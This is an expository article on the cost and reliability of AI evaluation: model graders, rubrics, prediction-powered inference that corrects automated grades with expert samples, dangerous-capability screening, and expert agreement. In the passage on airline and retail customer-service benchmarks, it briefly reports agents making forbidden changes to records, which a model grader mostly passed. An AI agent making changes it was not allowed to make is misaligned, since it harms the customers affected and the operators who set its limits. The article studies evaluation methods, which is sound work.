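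After each change of tasks, new models can't be compared with older ones unless someone runs the older models on the new set. Writing the new tasks is also difficult. Lambert (2026), in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, observes that developers have a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than anyone has of how to create meaningful tests at the frontier.

Having to replace tasks weakens the argument that a machine-checked test pays for itself over many models. Agents' Last Exam has a new public set about every six months. If the $48,000 set in the table lasted six months and the evaluator tested ten models in that time, each model's share would be $4,800. Expert-graded tasks also need replacing, but that costs only $9,600. With ten models per set, machine checking would cost more than twice as much as having experts grade short answers, but less than a third as much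 as having them grade long reports.

Software can cheaply make some replacement tasks by changing the file names, layouts and data in existing ones. A model that has memorised the end date of one lease then has to read the new lease to find the date. This protects against leakage, but the new task is no harder than the old one, so it is little help when the best models can already pass the test.

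## The case for letting models grade

A simple program can check whether a memo gives the correct end date for a lease, but not whether it explains the tenant's risks well. A language model can read the memo and grade it for far less than a lawyer would charge. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark of long research reports, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro graded 2,304 reports for $629, or 27 cents each. Paying an expert $100 an hour to spend an hour on each report would cost $230,400.

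Low prices also make regrading practical. Having a new panel of experts regrade old outputs is expensive, but a model can regrade all of them whenever the rubric changes, which would cost another $629 for DRBench Pro. Graders also improve as models do, so an evaluator can get a better grader without recruiting or training anybody.

### From prompt to verdict

A model grader consists of a language model and a prompt. For the lease memos, the prompt would contain instructions, the rubric, the lease, the memo and a format for the verdict. Under one rubric item, a memo might earn a point for warning that the landlord can end the lease early. The model writes a short explanation and a verdict on each item, and ordinary software extracts the verdicts and adds up the points.

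Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models as graders with five kinds of prompt. They excluded seven models at the start because these too often failed to give the verdict in a form software could read. The best prompt depended heavily on the model, so an evaluator who changes graders should test the prompt again. GPT-4o and several open models matched the human labels closely. But one person labelled all 534 items, and a second might have disagreed with some of the labels.

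Model grading became established in 2023, when Zheng, Chiang and colleagues published the first systematic study of it, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. The models they tested are long obsolete, but evaluators still use the grading methods they described. A grader can score a single answer or choose the better of two, with or without a reference answer to compare against.

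Asking a grader to choose between two answers brings out small differences, but the number of verdicts rises quickly with the number of models. Comparing every pair among 20 models takes 190 verdicts per question, while scoring each answer separately takes 20. Some graders also favour their own answers, and some favour the answer they read first, so evaluators often run each comparison in both orders. Scoring answers one at a time suits an evaluator who needs to know whether a model meets a fixed standard, because an answer can beat a worse one and still fall short. But these scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the grader changes.

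Reference answers help because a grader can accept a mistake it wouldn't have made. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 compare pairs of answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, including on problems it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to work out its own answer before grading cut the failures to six. Having it solve the problem separately, then showing it that solution as a reference, cut them to three.

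MT-Bench had 80 two-part questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on answers from six models. When ties were left out, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with one another 81% of the time. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. A grader can agree with people more often than they agree with one another just by making fewer mistakes. Two experts who are each right 90% of the time, with unrelated errors, agree on 82% of outputs, but a perfect grader would agree with each of them on 90%.

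Agreement also depended on which models GPT-4 was comparing. It rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for models far apart in quality. A developer choosing between two similar versions of a model should therefore expect agreement closer to 70%.

An evaluator can also combine the verdicts of several graders. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, found that a panel of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large one at less than a seventh of the cost. But Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how well nine leading models judge whether one sentence follows from another, using items with 100 human labels each. The nine provided about as much information as two independent graders, and the best single model matched or beat the panel.

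Because the models tended to make the same mistakes, the panel was equivalent to fewer independent graders than it had members. If the errors of n graders have an average correlation of ρ, the panel is equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent graders. Nine graders are equivalent to two when ρ is about 0.44, and at that correlation, adding more graders could never raise the figure above about 2.3.

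Disagreement among model graders is a useful warning. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a benchmark of financial reports, a panel of three models failed to reach a unanimous verdict on 616 items, and human analysts also split on 60% of those. An evaluator who can afford only a few expert grades could get them for the outputs where the models disagree.

### RAND's test of five methods

The simplest grading prompt contains the task, the whole rubric and the output, and asks for a score. In an experiment published in April 2026, Dev and colleagues compared this single-rubric method with four more elaborate ones:

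- Metaprompting has a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, with an expert persona and examples.
- The list-of-items method checks each item in a separate request, then adds up the points.
- Criteria decomposition has a model split a general rubric into weighted subcriteria.
- Prompt optimisation uses a software library called DSPy to search for the wording that gives the smallest error on synthetic examples.

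Dev and colleagues ran these methods with Claude 3.5 Haiku and four OpenAI models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and a mini version of each) on four datasets that experts had already graded. PERSUADE has 235 argumentative essays by school pupils. HarmBench has 596 model responses to harmful requests, with scores for how fully the model complied. The other two are the 48 BioTAQ biology answers and TwistDNA, the logs of agents trying to order DNA. The list-of-items method needs a definite list, so they used it only on the two biology datasets and used criteria decomposition on the other two.

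The grader's error is the average gap between its score and the experts' score, as a share of the scale. On TwistDNA's scale of 0 to 6, a grader that is off by one point on average has an error of about 17 percentage points. The table lists the errors for GPT-4.1 and for the weaker models that served as baselines.

| Error in percentage points | Baseline model | Single rubric | Metaprompting | List of items or decomposition | DSPy |
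|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PERSUADE | 28.6 | 13.4 | 13.1 | 13.6 | 20.2 |
| HarmBench | 34.6 | 9.8 | 43.6 | 23.5 | 46.9 |
| BioTAQ | none | 12.0 | 12.9 | 14.4 | 12.2 |
| TwistDNA | 12.9 | 3.8 | 13.3 | 8.6 | 18.8 |

The report's main finding is that the single-rubric method cut the error by 9 to 25 points compared with the baselines on TwistDNA and HarmBench, the only datasets where Dev and colleagues tested this difference for significance. But the baselines used essentially the same single-rubric prompt, so the reduction shows the benefit of a stronger model rather than a better prompt. The HarmBench baseline was Prometheus, an open model tuned for grading but built on a much older model. The TwistDNA baseline was GPT-4.1 nano, a small, cheap model.

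The evidence for simple prompts comes from comparing methods on the same model. With GPT-4.1, the single rubric had the lowest error on three datasets and was within 0.3 points of the lowest on the fourth. Dev and colleagues suspect that DSPy fitted its prompts too closely to the synthetic examples. Smaller models sometimes did better when they graded one item at a time. On BioTAQ, for instance, the list-of-items method cut Claude 3.5 Haiku's error from 26 points to 16.

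Dev and colleagues also compared GPT-4.1, using the single rubric, with a small pilot group of non-experts. Three administrative assistants each graded 47 essays, and three research assistants each graded all 48 BioTAQ answers. After adjusting for differences between individual graders, the model's error was 3 points lower than theirs on the essays, a statistically significant difference, and 1.5 points lower on the biology answers, which was not significant. One person's grading cost $300 for the essays and $240 for the biology answers. The model graded the essays for 19 cents in 10 seconds and the biology answers for 16 cents in 16 seconds. Even at a crowdsourcing site's pay rates, human grading would have cost at least 400 times as much.

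This is good evidence for using a model in place of untrained graders, but it doesn't show that a model can replace experts. Dev and colleagues took the experts' scores as the truth, so no grader could have done better than the experts. With only three people per dataset, the comparison was also imprecise, and on the biology answers it could reliably detect only differences of about 8 points or more. They left out reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, because these cost more, take longer and give less repeatable results. Newer graders may well do better than the five tested, but the work they have to grade has also become more sophisticated.

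### Writing the rubric once

Experts can put their judgment into a rubric and have a model apply it. At OpenAI, Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) did this for *PaperBench*, a benchmark that asks agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, including the code and experiments. They wrote each rubric with one of the replicated paper's authors, which took several weeks per paper. The 20 rubrics together contain 8,316 criteria.

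Each rubric is a tree. The replication as a whole is at the top, the paper's main contributions are below it, and the criteria at the ends of the branches are each marked pass or fail. Suppose one contribution has three criteria: the code exists (weight 1), it runs (weight 1), and the results match the paper's (weight 2). A submission that passes only the first two gets 50% for that contribution. If the contribution counts for 60% of the total score and the submission passes nothing else, it scores 30%.

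The grader grades one criterion at a time. A submission is often too long for the model to read in full, so the grader ranks the files by relevance and reads only the top ten. Even so, grading one paper takes around 50 million tokens of input. That still costs much less than hiring an expert, who may need tens of hours. Twenty hours at $100 an hour would come to $2,000.

Starace and colleagues tested their graders by comparing the verdicts with human grades on five partial replications. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the grader's passes that are correct) with recall (the share of correct passes that the grader finds). Random verdicts scored 0.49. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.83 at $66 a paper, and o1 scored 0.84 at about $830. GPT-4o cost $120 but scored only 0.73, so more expensive graders weren't always better. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that their grader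 is still less accurate than an expert.

Running an o1 agent on all 20 papers costs about $8,000, and grading its work with o3-mini adds $1,320. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts a full evaluation, including hardware, at about $9,500. Grading with o1 instead would cost $16,600, twice as much as running the agent, and would raise F1 by 0.01.

According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 dialogues in HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark. Some criteria describe what a good answer should contain and others what it should avoid. GPT-4.1 checks each criterion in a separate request. In the original study, its macro-F1 against physicians' grades (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met") was 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the test on a sample of 3,000 responses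 and got 0.707.

A score of 0.71 is lower than PaperBench's 0.83, but physicians don't always agree with one another either. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, checked its graders on 52 of the original English cases. The graders scored about 0.67 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.73 against one another.

HealthBench and PaperBench both grade each criterion separately. In RAND's experiment, grading this way gave GPT-4.1 no advantage. It may still suit PaperBench, which averages 416 criteria per paper, because RAND's list-of-items method had smaller errors on longer lists. However, few questions in the experiment had very long lists. HealthBench averages only about ten criteria per dialogue, which is within the range of RAND's biology lists.

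The form of the verdict can also matter. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), model graders' agreement with people was between 0.72 and 0.76 when the graders marked each criterion as met or not met. Allowing partial credit lowered agreement by about 20 points. Even without partial credit, agreement was at least 12 points below the highest agreement between people.

In finance and law, *PRBench* (2025) found that leading model graders matched experts about as well as the experts matched each other. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. If two graders would agree on half the items by chance and actually agree on 80%, kappa is 0.6. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, reports a similar result, with 79% agreement between its grader and three legal experts and a kappa of 0.59. The table compares four studies that also measured how well people matched one another.

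| Study | Measure | Grader and people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, chat answers | Agreement without ties | 85% | 81% |
| *FinResearchBench II*, financial reports | Agreement | 85% | 81% |
| *PRBench*, finance and law | Kappa | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| *JHealthBench-L*, English medical cases | Macro-F1 | 0.67 | 0.73 |

A model can agree with a lawyer as often as a second lawyer does and still give a less accurate score. If two lawyers disagree about 20 memos in 100, each may be the more lenient on ten, so their pass rates are the same. If a model instead passes 20 memos that the lawyer fails, and agrees on the rest, its pass rate is 20 points higher. An evaluator therefore needs to know the direction of the disagreements as well as their number.

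A model is also a poor substitute for a machine check that already works. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) reports on 2,160 episodes of a benchmark in which customer-service agents change airline and retail records. A model grader that read the transcripts repeated its verdicts 98.2% of the time, but agreed with the benchmark's check of the final records on only 56.2% of episodes. In 11 episodes the agent made a forbidden change, and the grader passed at least ten. A simple rule that compared whether a change should have happened with whether one did caught all 11. It makes sense for software to check the records and for a model to grade what software can't, such as whether the agent explained a refusal clearly.

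### Finding errors in research papers

Some of the strongest evidence that graders are improving comes from economics. From January to April 2026, a project at the University of Zurich used AI to generate 1,000 papers evaluating government policies, far more than its researchers could afford to have experts review. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) therefore introduced CRED, a classification of research errors and a benchmark that tests whether models can find them.

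Their September 2026 results show recall, here the share of known errors that a model detects, rising from around 30% to 99% in about eighteen months. The best models still missed one error in six in February 2026, but in July Codex 5.6 Sol became the first to reach 99%. The lowest price for finding half the errors also fell, to about one-ninetieth of what it was a year earlier.

The 99% figure applies to papers with a single error. Recall falls when a paper has several, and the models' stated confidence is too unreliable to show which papers still need a human reader. Other tests give lower figures. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), the best systems found 71% of the errors planted in astrophysics papers and 81% of those in machine-learning papers, and did worse on the subtlest errors. Part of the gap may come from differences between the models, but the choice of papers and errors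 clearly matters too.

A checker can have high recall and still grade inaccurately, since one that flagged every paper would catch every error. Suppose 20 of 100 papers contain a serious error, and a checker flags 99% of those but also 30% of the sound ones. It would flag about 44 papers, 24 of them wrongly, which would put the share of sound papers at 56% when the true figure is 80%. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert assess whether flagged problems were real, but for an earlier model, Codex 5.5, so that result can't be combined with the 99%.

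Planted errors may also be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which planted 100 errors in ten papers, calls this its most important limitation. Someone who plants an error has to think of it first, so the test may leave out mistakes that nobody expects. A grader must also judge how much an error matters. A wrong label on a chart and a flaw that overturns the conclusion each count as one detection, but only the second should make a paper fail.

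*To Err Is Human* (2025) measured precision and recall separately. To estimate precision, people checked 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published papers. To estimate recall, the researchers planted 90 errors in 15 copies of papers and counted how many the checker found. They could count only the planted errors because nobody had a complete list of the mistakes already in the papers. Experts would need a long time to make such a list, but thoroughly checking a small sample of papers would show both how often the checker misses real mistakes and how often it raises false alarms.

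## The case for combining a few expert grades with many automated ones

An evaluator who can afford expert grades on only some outputs can have a model grade all of them and experts regrade a random sample. The average difference between the experts' grades and the model's on that sample shows how lenient or strict the model is, and the evaluator can use it to correct the score for the whole set. This removes the model's bias, and the automated grades make the score more precise than the expert sample alone would. The method, called prediction-powered inference, dates from 2023.

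Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, tested this combination on translations that people had already scored. They repeatedly drew a sample, kept between 20 and 200 of the human scores, hid the rest, and estimated the difference in quality between two translation systems. The 95% intervals based only on GEMBA, a model grader, were narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. Combining GEMBA with the human scores brought that share close to 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from the human scores alone. Even adding BLEU, a word-matching score from 2002, to the human scores narrowed the intervals a little.

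### How the bias cancels

Suppose a model grades N outputs and experts also grade n of them, chosen at random. The estimate of the true score is:

estimate = average automated grade on all N + average of (expert grade − automated grade) on the n

For example, a model grades 585 lease memos and passes 327 of them, or 55.9%. Experts regrade 140 of the memos and pass 71, whereas the model had passed 80, so the average gap is −9/140, or −6.4 percentage points. The corrected pass rate is 55.9 − 6.4 = 49.5%.

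If the model's pass rate is b points too high on average, the first average rises by b and the average gap falls by b, so the two effects cancel whatever b is. The evaluator doesn't need to know why the model is lenient or which memos it gets wrong.

The same calculation can start from the experts' pass rate on their sample, which was 50.7%. The model passed 57.1% of that sample but only 55.9% of all the memos, so the sample was probably a little better than average. Subtracting that 1.2-point difference gives 49.5% again. Here the experts' grades provide the score, and the model's grades correct for chance differences between the sample and the full set of memos.

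If the automated grader is poor, adjusting fully for its grades can add more noise than it removes. According to *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026), the basic method is less precise than using expert grades alone when the variance of the automated grades is more than twice their covariance with the expert grades. If the two sets of grades have the same variance, this means a correlation (ρ) below 0.5.

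Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this by multiplying the adjustment by a weight, λ. A weight of 0 ignores the model and a weight of 1 gives the basic method. Any fixed weight leaves the estimate unbiased, so the evaluator can choose the one with the smallest variance. If σ² is the variance of the expert grades, V the variance of the automated grades and C their covariance, the variance of the estimate is:

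σ²/n − (1/n − 1/N) × (2λC − λ²V)

The best weight is λ = C/V. Substituting it, and using ρ² = C²/(σ²V), gives:

variance = σ² × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N]

The automated grades account for a share ρ² of the variation in the expert grades. That share averages out over all N outputs, while the rest averages out only over the n outputs that experts grade. In the memo example, a weight of 0.8 would give an estimate of 49.7%.

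*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives an equivalent formula and a rule of thumb from it. When automated grades are plentiful, the number of expert grades needed for a given precision falls by a fraction of about ρ², so a correlation of ρ = 0.7 cuts the number by about half.

### The same $10,000

In the earlier example, $10,000 bought either 181 expert grades, with a standard error of 3.7 points, or 1,960 model grades, with a total error of 6.1 points because the model was too lenient. A run cost $5, a model grade $0.10 and an expert grade $50. At those prices, the best share of outputs to send to experts is:

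n/N = √[((1 − ρ²)/ρ²) × ($5.10 ÷ $50)]

With ρ = 0.8, experts grade 24% of the outputs that the model grades. The evaluator can afford about 585 model-graded outputs, with experts also grading about 140 of them. The standard error is 3.0 points, with no bias from the model grader. Raising the budget to $40,000 would halve the error to 1.5 points, whereas the lenient model alone would still be off by 6 points.

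The table shows how much the results depend on ρ. The last column compares the cost of combining expert and automated grades with the cost of reaching the same standard error using experts alone.

| Correlation (ρ) | Outputs graded by the model | Also graded by experts | Standard error | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 305 | 169 | 3.6 points | 4% |
| 0.6 | 379 | 161 | 3.5 points | 11% |
| 0.8 | 585 | 140 | 3.0 points | 33% |
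| 0.9 | 779 | 120 | 2.6 points | 52% |

The saving at ρ = 0.8 is only about half the 64% predicted by the rule of thumb, because each extra output needs a $5 run. If the outputs already existed and the evaluator paid only for grading, the saving would be 60%.

A correlation of 0.8 is also optimistic for much open-ended work. If a grader and the experts each pass half the outputs, a correlation that high requires them to agree on 90% of outputs. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2's choices between chatbot answers matched people's in 68.34% of comparisons. If each side wins about half the time and ties are rare, the correlation is about 0.37, and the combined method does no better than experts alone in this example. In finance and law, model graders reached a kappa of about 0.6 against experts. Kappa equals the correlation when two graders pass the same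 share of outputs, so the saving there might be around 11%, though the correlation for whole outputs could differ from that for single rubric items. When the grader is no better than the model it grades, the method can in theory save at most about half the expert grades.

When comparing two models, the value of automated grades depends on how closely the difference between the models' automated grades correlates with the difference between their expert grades. Chen and colleagues point out that this correlation can be much higher or lower than the correlation between automated and expert grades for either model alone. A grader that reliably spots good memos may still be poor at telling which of two good memos is better. Giving both models the same tasks helps. On the six translation datasets that Gao and colleagues used, giving the two systems different inputs increased the variance of the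 combined estimate by between 11% and 167% on average.

### Whose outputs the experts must grade

The correction works only if the experts' sample represents all the outputs. Suppose the model grader is 2 points too lenient on short memos and 10 points too lenient on long ones, and half the memos are long. The average bias is 6 points. If the experts grade only short memos to save time, they will measure a bias of 2 points, and the corrected score will still be 4 points too high. Drawing the sample at random prevents this, and the only drawback is that the experts lose the time they would have saved.

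The sample also has to come from the model under test, and 140 new expert grades cost $7,000 for each model. One way to avoid that cost is to use old expert grades to estimate how often the automated grader passes good and bad outputs, then apply those rates to every model. Suppose the grader passes 96% of model A's good memos and 16% of its bad ones. If it passes 56% of A's memos overall, the corrected pass rate is (56 − 16)/(96 − 16), or 50%.

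Now suppose model B writes more persuasively, so that the grader passes 30% of its bad memos. B's true pass rate is 45%, but the grader passes 59.7% of its memos. Correcting that figure with the grader's error rates on A's memos gives 54.6%, so B appears almost 5 points better than A when it is actually 5 points worse.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind in real data, using biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam. Each grader's score was the share of correct answers it passed minus the share of wrong answers it passed, so a perfect grader scores 1 and a random one scores 0. Mistral Large scored 0.38 when grading answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 when grading answers from Gemma 3. Applying the same correction to both models could produce a confident estimate that the better one was worse. On maths questions,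 the grader performed more similarly on the two models, and the estimates remained relatively reliable. An evaluator can't tell which case applies without some expert grades for each model, which reduces the saving.

Two other conditions are easier to meet. The evaluator shouldn't use the same expert grades to improve the grader's prompt and to correct its score, because the grader will then look more accurate on those outputs than it is on the rest. The expert sample also has to be large enough for the usual error formulas to work. In simulations by Gao and colleagues, a standard test produced too many false positives when there were few human grades. A permutation test, which compares the result with what random changes of sign would produce, was more reliable but less able to detect real differences.

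Even when all these conditions hold, the method only estimates the score the experts would have given. If the experts are too lenient, the corrected score will be too high.

### Choosing which outputs to send

A random sample may by chance contain too many of the outputs that the model grades highly. Stratified sampling prevents this by sorting the outputs into groups, or strata, and drawing from each. An evaluator could rank the memos by the model's score, divide them into ten equal groups, and have experts grade 14 from each.

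*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combined stratified sampling with the bias correction, using a separate weight for each group. On a dataset of summaries, 300 human ratings plus the automated grades gave about as much precision as 600 human ratings alone.

The sampling may matter more than the correction. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, compared the parts of the method on three sets of human preferences between answers and on 19 question-answering systems. Their reference method sampled from ten score groups in proportion to each group's size and averaged only the human grades. For the preference data, this cut the squared error by between 7% and 38% compared with sampling without score groups. Adding the best possible linear correction reduced it by another 1% to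 3.5%.

Both steps use the same information. Once every group has its proper share of the sample, little chance error remains for the model's scores to correct. Evaluators can therefore get most of the benefit from a method that needs no fitted weight, though using too many groups can increase the error. With 100 human grades, one of the preference datasets had 40 groups, 30 of which had only two grades each, and halving the number of groups reduced the error.

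Another refinement is to send experts a larger share of the outputs that the model grades with low confidence. If experts grade only those outputs and the model's grades stand for the rest, every confident mistake stays in the score. For example, if the model grades 445 of 585 memos with high confidence and wrongly passes 6% of those, the pass rate will be 4.6 points too high even if the experts grade the other 140 correctly.

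To avoid that bias, every output needs some chance of going to an expert. Suppose experts grade half of the doubtful memos and a tenth of the confident ones. The evaluator then weights each group properly by counting the gap on each expert-graded memo twice if it is doubtful and ten times if it is confident. In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025), the best chance of selecting an output is proportional to the typical size of the automated grader's error on it, up to a threshold above which experts grade every output.

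Their method needed only about 40% of the usual budget to estimate how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 to within about 5 points. But the "expert" in that test was a majority vote of ten verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the cheap grader was a small model trained to predict Gemini's verdicts. A lawyer's verdicts may be harder for a small model to predict. Most of the saving also came from combining the two graders, because picking out doubtful cases did little better than choosing at random, both in this test and on a question-answering dataset with human grades.

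Relying on an automated grader's confidence can make the estimate worse. When Liu and colleagues used that confidence to decide how many human grades each score group should get, the squared error fell for 13 of the 19 question-answering systems, by as much as 49.5%, but rose by 71.7% for one of the others. That system's highest-scoring group had scores close to 1, which suggested that people would pass nearly everything in it. The method therefore cut the group's human grades from 25 to five, but people passed only 77%. An evaluator who has no evidence that the grader's confidence is lower when it is wrong should sample the groups in proportion to their size.

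Before choosing any of these methods, it helps to know how closely the automated grader agrees with experts. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) selects outputs for experts to grade in order to estimate that agreement, rather than the tested model's score. Several other models first grade every output as stand-ins for the experts. The method then draws 20 random samples and sends the experts only the one in which the grader's agreement with the stand-ins is closest to their agreement over the whole set.

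Across 15 sets of human ratings, Metric Match reduced the average error in the estimated agreement by 18.7% and the number of human grades needed by 32.5%. In a medical example, it saved 25 grades, worth $1,042 at $500 an hour. The advantage holds on average, but the method beat a random sample in only about 54% of individual trials, and in about half of them by 50 human grades. It also doesn't guarantee an unbiased estimate, so it suits a small pilot study better than the final score.

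### Testing against a threshold

Sometimes an evaluator only needs to know whether a model is good enough. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for this that allows for a model grader's mistakes. Suppose a law firm will use a model only if fewer than 25% of its memos are bad. Experts and a model grader both grade the same 100 memos, and the model grader flags 90% of the bad ones and 10% of the good ones. If exactly 25% of all memos were bad, the model grader would flag 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 75%, or 30%, of them.

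The grader then marks 10,000 more memos. The test lowers the limit for passing from 30% of memos flagged to 25%, because the grader's error rates are estimated from only 100 expert grades and could be wrong. This keeps the chance of accepting an unfit model to about 5%. The 25% limit assumes that 25 of the 100 expert-graded memos were bad. Nearly all of the five-point margin comes from uncertainty about the error rates, so marking another 10,000 memos would hardly reduce it.

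A flag rate of 25% corresponds to 18.8% of memos being bad. The limit would be 17.9% with the 100 expert grades alone, so the 10,000 automated grades raise it by less than a percentage point. A better grader would raise it more, and a slightly worse one would make the test less useful than the expert grades alone. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, prediction-powered inference usually detected acceptable models more often than their test did, but their test shows which kind of mistake the grader makes. They tried the test on toxic comments and unsafe responses, not on capability. The 5% limit is also approximate, and it is less reliable when there are very few expert grades or failures are rare.

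### Cheap screens for dangerous capabilities

Developers can also use automated and expert testing in sequence. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a developer might start with automatically graded biology questions. If the model scores below a threshold, testing stops. Otherwise, experts study it in depth, perhaps by trying to misuse it themselves or by measuring how much it helps novices in a laboratory. A coarse first test can save money on ordinary benchmarks too, but here it can put people in danger if it wrongly clears a model.

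The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, had this structure. Automated "scalable evaluations" had thresholds set in advance. "Deep dives", such as expert red-teaming (deliberate attempts to bring out harmful behaviour) and laboratory studies, could provide further evidence on whether a model had reached a dangerous level of capability.

Suppose a developer tests 20 models a year, four of which have a dangerous capability. An expert study costs $200,000 and always gives the right answer, while a screen costs $5,000. Treating a dangerous model as safe costs $5 million. The table compares three screens with an expert study of every model. All the figures are illustrative.

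| | Expert studies a year | Testing cost | Dangerous models missed | Total cost, with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No screen | 20 | $4.00 million | 0 | $4.00 million |
| Catches 90%, flags 25% of safe models | 7.6 | $1.62 million | 0.4 | $3.62 million |
| Catches 50%, flags 25% of safe models | 6 | $1.30 million | 2 | $11.30 million |
| Catches 99%, flags 60% of safe models | 13.6 | $2.81 million | 0.04 | $3.01 million |

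The screen that misses half the dangerous models has the lowest testing cost because it triggers the fewest expert studies. But when the cost of those misses is included, it costs almost three times as much as having no screen. The best of the three has a low threshold and sends most safe models for unnecessary expert study.

Some misses come from biased grading. If the threshold is 50% and a model can do 55% of the tasks, a grader that is 6 points too strict would give it 49% on average. With 1,960 outputs, the score would fall below the threshold about four times in five. A score corrected with expert grades, with a standard error of 3 points, would fall below it about one time in 20. Spending a little on expert grading at the screening stage can therefore prevent a much more expensive mistake.

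Correcting the grades doesn't help if the model never shows what it can do. It may refuse to answer, or run out of tokens before it finishes. An expert would also fail those outputs, so the gap between expert and automated grades would be zero. The developer has to deal with this when running the model, for example by testing a version trained not to refuse and allowing a generous token budget.

If a miss cost $100 million instead of $5 million, even the screen that catches 99% of dangerous models would cost more than studying all 20. At that cost, a screen that flags 25% of safe models would have to catch at least 99.4% of dangerous ones to be worth using. To show that it did, with 95% confidence, a developer would have to test it on about 500 models known to be dangerous, which is more than anyone has, and it would have to catch every one.

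A developer can get some evidence by studying a random sample of the models that pass the screen. With the 90% screen, studying one in four would add about three studies a year, at a cost of $620,000. Finding a dangerous model in the sample would show that the threshold is too high. But the screen clears a dangerous model about once every two and a half years, so a one-in-four check would find one only about once a decade.

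## Do experts agree enough to serve as the standard?

Paying experts, using model graders and combining the two all depend on expert grades, which serve as the score, a test of the model grader or a correction to it. Machine-checked tests depend on them less, because experts only have to agree on what counts as correct. Dev and colleagues took expert grades as the truth in their own experiment, but they warn that human graders make mistakes and that evaluators should be cautious about treating human grades as a gold standard.

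If two qualified people often give the same output different grades, either someone is wrong or there is no single right grade.

### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement is the share of outputs on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high simply because most outputs pass. Suppose two lawyers grade the same 100 lease memos:

| | Lawyer B passes | Lawyer B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
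| Lawyer A passes | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Lawyer A fails | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The lawyers agree on 80 memos, so raw agreement is 80%. But if each had passed 80 memos at random, they would both have passed about 64 and both failed about four, for an agreement of 68%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the graders achieved:

κ = (raw agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.38

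A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Kappa is modest here because the lawyers often disagree about which memos are bad. Of the 30 memos that at least one lawyer failed, both failed only 10.

Kappa also depends on the share of outputs that are good, which makes it hard to compare across studies. Two lawyers who each misjudge a random 10% of memos will agree on 82% of them, however many of the memos are good. Their kappa is 0.64 if half the memos are good but only 0.39 if 90% are. As models improve, kappa can therefore fall even though the graders are as accurate as before. Reporting the pass rates and raw agreement alongside kappa helps readers recognize when this has happened.

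### How often professionals agree in GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark, tests models on professional work from 44 mostly digital occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work, with deliverables such as spreadsheets, slide decks and design files. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and ran its grading study on those.

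Graders from the relevant occupation saw the request and any reference files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. Each comparison of a model's work with a human professional's took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. In the original results, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, beat or tied the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The top model has since reached about 74%.

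The graders could sometimes guess which work was a model's, because Grok occasionally referred to itself by name and OpenAI's models often used em dashes. If graders recognised a model's work and shared a dislike of it, they would agree more often without being more accurate.

To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 minus the gap between two scores, so a win and a tie count as half agreement. Agreement between two experts averaged 70.8%. Agreement between experts and an automated grader built on GPT-5 was 65.7%. When other experts reviewed comparisons that GPT-5 had lost, they preferred GPT-5's work in 23% of their ratings.

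The automated grader and the experts probably differ more in accuracy than the five-point gap in agreement rates. If every comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and graders make unrelated mistakes, then experts who agree with one another 70.8% of the time are each right about 82% of the time. Under the same assumptions, a grader that agrees with them 65.7% of the time is right about 74% of the time, a gap of about eight points.

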